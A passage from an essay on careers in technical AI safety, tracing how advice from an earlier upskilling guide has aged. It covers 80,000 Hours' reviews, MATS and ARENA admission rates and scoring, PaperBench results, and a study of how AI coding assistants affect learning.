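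The case for level 6 is better supported. Mukobi asked researchers or engineers at most of the organisations doing experimental safety work, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood. They all said that reading a recent paper and implementing it efficiently was a sign of a strong candidate and a good way to learn. It was less clear how fast counted as efficient. One reader objected in the comments that 10 to 20 hours for a paper was much too fast, and pointed out that DeepMind was willing to wait a few hundred hours. Another comment cited Ziegler as someone who had become very employable through traditional deep reinforcement learning, but added that this might be changing as new work in that field adopted transformers too.

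Mukobi listed Rogers-Smith's guide and MLAB as sources, so some of Olsson's advice may have reached Mukobi indirectly. Mukobi also warned that even capable people who followed the levels on their own could easily fail for lack of support, and urged them to find a mentor and others to study with.

### 80,000 Hours' career review of 2023

In 2023, 80,000 Hours replaced its short guide with a much longer one, *AI safety technical research*. The new guide acknowledges drawing largely on Rogers-Smith and includes the 2018 guide only in a long list of further reading. It is more cautious about how long preparation takes. Strong software engineers could still apply immediately for some jobs, but other people might need several years to prepare, and a shortage of managers made the jobs hard to get.

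The review offers would-be engineers two tests of fit. The first comes from DeepMind's safety researchers, who had written that they would probably want to interview anyone who shared their interests and could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. This is more forgiving than Carey's advice, since an engineer who took 300 hours would pass despite exceeding Carey's normal range. The second is Jones's question about a major ML library. Rogers-Smith had cautioned that this question identifies people Anthropic would expect to contribute in their first week, not everyone who could learn the job.

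Other roles have different tests. For theoretical research, a decent sign is that the reader could have got into a top-ten PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science if they had spent their degree preparing for it. Most research leads have a PhD, and getting into a top-20 ML PhD programme probably takes a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

Replicating papers is now one of several ways to gain experience. 80,000 Hours considers a job in ML engineering the best way to become good at it, and also suggests bootcamps and learning a subfield such as language processing. For replications, it recommends getting feedback on the choice of papers before spending more than about 100 hours, and publishing the code or a blog post as proof of the work. At the end of its advice on theoretical research, the review also warns that independent study is "fairly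 tough for many" because it has much less structure and mentorship. This warning applies just as well to someone debugging PPO alone.

### How much influence the guide had

By then many readers had probably encountered Olsson's advice through Rogers-Smith's guide. *AI safety researcher career review* lists that guide as its top recommendation for people who already know the field, and the AI Safety Fundamentals course later published a version by Rogers-Smith and Adam Jones. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* still lists the 2018 guide as a highlight on technical safety research.

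None of the advisers and course organisers who recommended the guide measured how many readers changed careers because of it. Their links and credits show only that they thought it useful. The nearest figure is for the alignment course. *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) reports that the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%. The course may not have caused all of that rise, and the guide was at most one of eleven optional readings in its seventh week.

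By 2024, advice to beginners had begun to include replicating only a paper's key results, since repeating every experiment wasted time. It also included a forecast that ML engineering skill would matter less as AI systems got better at writing code, although people would still need to understand deep learning to decide which experiments to run.

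## Whether the advice fits hiring and AI coding tools in 2025 and 2026

The details a reader would have acted on first are now out of date. The guide assumed TensorFlow, whereas 80,000 Hours now suggests learning PyTorch. OpenAI has closed the software job on the guide's list, and Ought, which had wanted specialists in functional programming, went on to build an AI research assistant called Elicit. Effective Altruism Grants is closed, so people who need money to retrain will have to look elsewhere. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, points them to funders such as Coefficient Giving and Manifund.

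Of the guide's four subfields, interpretability is still a large part of what newcomers learn. ARENA gave it a full week in its May–June 2026 course, and more participants chose that week as their favourite than any other, although one asked whether it deserved so much time when the industry's priorities were shifting. Participants still built DQN and PPO agents, as Ziegler had, but the single week on reinforcement learning also covered training language models from human feedback and from rewards that a program can check. Anthropic offered adversarial robustness as one of the research areas in the pilot of its fellowship. ARENA's timetable does not include the remaining subfield, mathematical proofs about neural networks.

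A newcomer today would also encounter evaluations and AI control, which the guide did not mention. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, and they take up another of ARENA's weeks. AI control is the study of how to prevent a model from doing harm even if it has bad aims. Someone who spent six weeks on Atari games in 2026 would learn to debug, but would learn little about either subject.

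### What 80,000 Hours advises now

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* listed 67 resources, but not Olsson's guide. It included Jones's post on engineers, Mukobi's seven levels, ARENA's curriculum, and a Google ML course that the guide had also recommended. Much of what replaced the guide teaches people to build things themselves, so the omission does not mean that 80,000 Hours rejected the guide's method.

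How newcomers should divide their time has changed more. In an interview with Qureshi in May 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recommended a new guide by one of its advisers on getting into AI safety in three months. The adviser wants everyone to spend a couple of dozen hours reading and listening to material about AI risk, enough to hold a 30-minute conversation with someone in the field. Applicants should have a view on how fast AI may progress, which problems matter most and which organisations have a sensible plan. The 2022 note on Olsson's guide, which played down the need for such knowledge, is now poor advice, because employers reject some otherwise promising applicants who cannot explain what the organisation is trying to do.

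The adviser also writes that most jobs do not require someone to implement a transformer, and that it is often enough to know what one is and why it matters. This advice is for future policy researchers and operations staff as well as engineers. Todd told Qureshi that many organisations were short of people to handle management, hiring and accounts. The adviser says that research-heavy jobs need more specialised knowledge, so the remark about transformers is not a reason for an aspiring research engineer to skip the guide's main coding exercise.

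Three months is also a best case. The adviser thinks "people from many backgrounds" can do it in that time if they are efficient and driven, but suggests those without relevant experience may first need a year in an ordinary job, such as software engineering. One engineer who made the move tells others to expect about a year of study and job hunting. Ziegler took about four months from deciding to retrain to starting at OpenAI, and he had advantages that most people lack.

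The old and new advice agree on contacting people. Olsson told readers to email the team they hoped to join, and the adviser thinks half an hour with someone in the field can teach more than a month of private study. The new guide puts more weight on publishing. 80,000 Hours surveyed almost 40 AI safety organisations, which consistently wanted applicants to show their work in public. But the adviser says side projects are no "silver bullet" for someone with little experience of the job they want.

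### How many people get in

The guide described a field with very few jobs but barely covered the competition for them. Training programs have become a common way into the field, and plenty of data is now available on the competition for places. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, or 5.7%. On the empirical track, the closest to research engineering, 107 of 1,683 applicants received offers, or 6.4%. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

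ARENA is about as hard to get into. It received about 370 applications for 30 places in the course that began in January 2026. For the course that began in May, it received 571 applications and 27 people started, or one applicant in 21. Fewer participants now resemble the guide's intended readers. Seven people in the January course had worked as software engineers for at least a year, compared with four in the May course, where twelve held or were studying for a doctorate.

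Anthropic's fellowship has the most open entry rules. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) advertises a four-month programme starting in January 2027 that requires strong Python but no doctorate, ML experience or published papers. MATS also welcomes technical researchers who have never done ML. These minimum requirements are lower than those in the 2018 guide, but they are a poor predictor of who gets a place when twenty people apply for it.

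MATS reports that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but it picks people who already have a good chance of getting such jobs. ARENA surveyed its 26 finishers on the last day of the May–June course. Six had full-time safety jobs lined up, all secured before the course began. Another six were in the middle of a hiring process, two of them because of contacts or openings they had found through the course. The other fourteen were still applying, planned to apply later or did not want a job in the field. A survey on the last day is too early to show how many jobs a course leads to, so the six confirmed jobs are not evidence for or against the course's effect on getting jobs.

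People who do not get into ARENA can study its material online, much as the guide's readers studied on their own. Participants in the May course, who had never tried learning the material alone, guessed that it would have taken them 9.6 weeks, compared with five weeks in London. At 40 hours a week, 9.6 weeks is 384 hours, nearly twice the guide's minimum of 200. One participant doubted that the course was much faster than studying alone, but valued the structure and motivation it gave them to do the work at all.

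### What selectors test

The same analysis of MATS's summer round gives the formula it used to rank empirical applicants. Language models graded each application against set criteria, and the programme combined the grades as

score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S,

where R is research skill, T technical execution and S soft skills. Technical execution was itself a mixture:

T = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics.

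ML engineering therefore counted for 0.35 × 0.50 = 17.5% of the score and software engineering for 10.5%. These two skills, which the guide was meant to develop, made up 28% together, and research skill made up half. An engineer with 9 out of 10 for technical execution, 3 for research and 6 for soft skills would score 5.55 overall. A researcher with 5 for technical execution, 8 for research and 6 for soft skills would score 6.65. MATS trains researchers, so a team looking for a pure engineer would probably weight the skills differently. Still, the guide's advice to leave research for later would put an applicant at a disadvantage under this scoring.

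Some AI safety programs still use coding tests to select participants. Applicants to the empirical track of MATS's winter 2027 round who pass the first stage may face a three-to-five-hour coding assessment, and ARENA used puzzles like those on the practice site LeetCode to select its January participants. People who do well on such tests do not necessarily do better research. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines three earlier rounds that all used the same commercial coding test. A randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But participants' scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

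This is a bit weaker as evidence against using the test than the analysis claims. Most people with low scores never got in, so mentors rated a group whose scores were fairly similar, and that alone can hide a real relationship between scores and ratings. Each round also had only 57 to 71 people with both a score and a rating. The safer conclusion is that a few extra points on a coding test do little to predict which of two good programmers will do better in the job.

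Most of these tests still require unaided programming. In its July 2025 guidance, Anthropic let candidates use its model Claude to polish an application, but told them to do take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless it said otherwise. Candidates for ARENA and MATS must also be able to write good code without a language model, even though researchers now use one constantly at work. This is a practical reason to keep some of the guide's method, since someone who has only directed a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code with little help) may fail these tests before anyone asks about their research.

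### What coding agents can already do

OpenAI's PaperBench, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues published in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can replicate ML research. An agent receives one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 ML conference and has to write all the code itself, without using the original authors' code. The testers then run the program on a fresh machine, and a second AI system marks it against a detailed list of requirements written with the help of the paper's authors. The lists for the 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements in total. An agent can earn partial credit, for example for a correct algorithm, even if the final results do not match the paper's.

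The best agent in the original study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21%. On three of the papers, ML doctoral students and graduates reached 41% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model reached 27%. These models are now well out of date, so their scores are no reason to think that replication is still safe from automation. In May 2026, Todd described AI as "very good" at software tasks lasting several hours.

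The guide's exercises were also much easier than PaperBench's. DQN and PPO have had public code for years, so an agent can draw on many working examples of what the learner is trying to build.

Agents still do some things badly. Todd told Qureshi that AI was still far from being able to do most jobs. *The serious people are in War Mode*, a retrospective on one MATS round, describes Claude as very bad at getting another language model to produce a coherent, high-quality dataset and then checking it. This is one person's experience, and a newer model may already do better.

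Agents can now do much of the software engineering and ML implementation that the guide taught. But someone still has to notice their mistakes, which is difficult without knowing how ML experiments go wrong. Todd argued that engineers who review AI-written code had become busier and more valuable. It is unclear how long this will last. He also cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028.

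### A repository as proof of skill

Reimplementing a paper used to teach the learner to debug and leave them with a program to show employers. With a coding agent, a learner can now produce the program without learning to debug.

In 2018, a working copy of PPO on GitHub was decent evidence that its owner could write one. In 2026, the owner may simply have asked an AI coding tool to write it. DeepMind's test of reproducing a typical paper, which 80,000 Hours still quotes, has the same problem unless someone knows how the applicant did it. A record of the work is harder to fake convincingly, especially if the applicant has to answer questions about it. For example, someone who had traced Ziegler's entropy bug could explain why increasing the entropy bonus changed nothing. An employer could also ask the applicant to change one part of the program and predict the effect.

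Public work can still help an applicant stand out. MATS looks for blog posts, open-source projects and research contributions as signs that someone can learn quickly and produce meaningful results. A small new finding, or a careful account of why a published result failed to hold up, is better evidence than reimplementing a well-known algorithm yet again.

### Learning with an assistant

The best evidence on learning comes from a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone had to complete short coding tasks with Trio and then take a quiz. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code for them, and half worked without one.

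The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was biggest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably part of why they learned more.

People who handed the coding over to the assistant generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored 65% or more. The researchers did not assign people to these habits, so the higher scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The experiment also covered a single short session with a library, which is very different from six weeks of reinforcement learning. But it tested the skill that the guide wanted people to acquire, and the result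 supports struggling with the code for a while before asking for the answer.

The case for this is stronger in ML because many ML bugs, like Ziegler's, never crash the program. A learner who has never looked for such a bug may not suspect one when an agent reports that training went well.

### By hand, or straight to research?

Courses still have people code the core algorithms themselves. One ARENA participant said the day spent building GPT-2 from scratch felt like learning months of work in a few hours. Participants' average confidence that they could build a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6 out of 10, though their confidence may not match their ability. When ARENA asked participants what it should add, agentic coding was among the most common requests. A course that ignored coding agents would leave people poorly prepared for the job.

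Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends starting research much sooner than the guide advised. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), which is on 80,000 Hours' list, he suggests spending no more than about a month on the basics, then doing tiny research projects of one to five days, and later sprints of a week or two. He encourages people to use language models throughout. Olsson had advised beginners against novel research because they already had enough to learn. With an agent doing much of the coding, a beginner can now test a research idea in days and get early practice at the skill that MATS weighted most heavily.

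Nanda's advice is better suited to future researchers, especially in interpretability, where they can often run useful experiments on existing models without training new ones. It is riskier for someone who wants to run large training jobs, where a silent bug can waste weeks of computing. That person needs more practice at finding bugs, and won't get it if a coding agent fixes every bug immediately.

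A learner can use AI for some parts of a project and work without it on others. A 2025 Northeastern University course on building software around language models took this approach because its students needed to learn to code with AI, but would not become experts if AI did all their coding. The teachers marked the parts of each assignment where students could use a language model and told them to turn it off for the rest. Someone teaching themselves PPO could similarly write the loss function and track down its bugs unaided, and leave the plotting and the Atari set-up to an agent.
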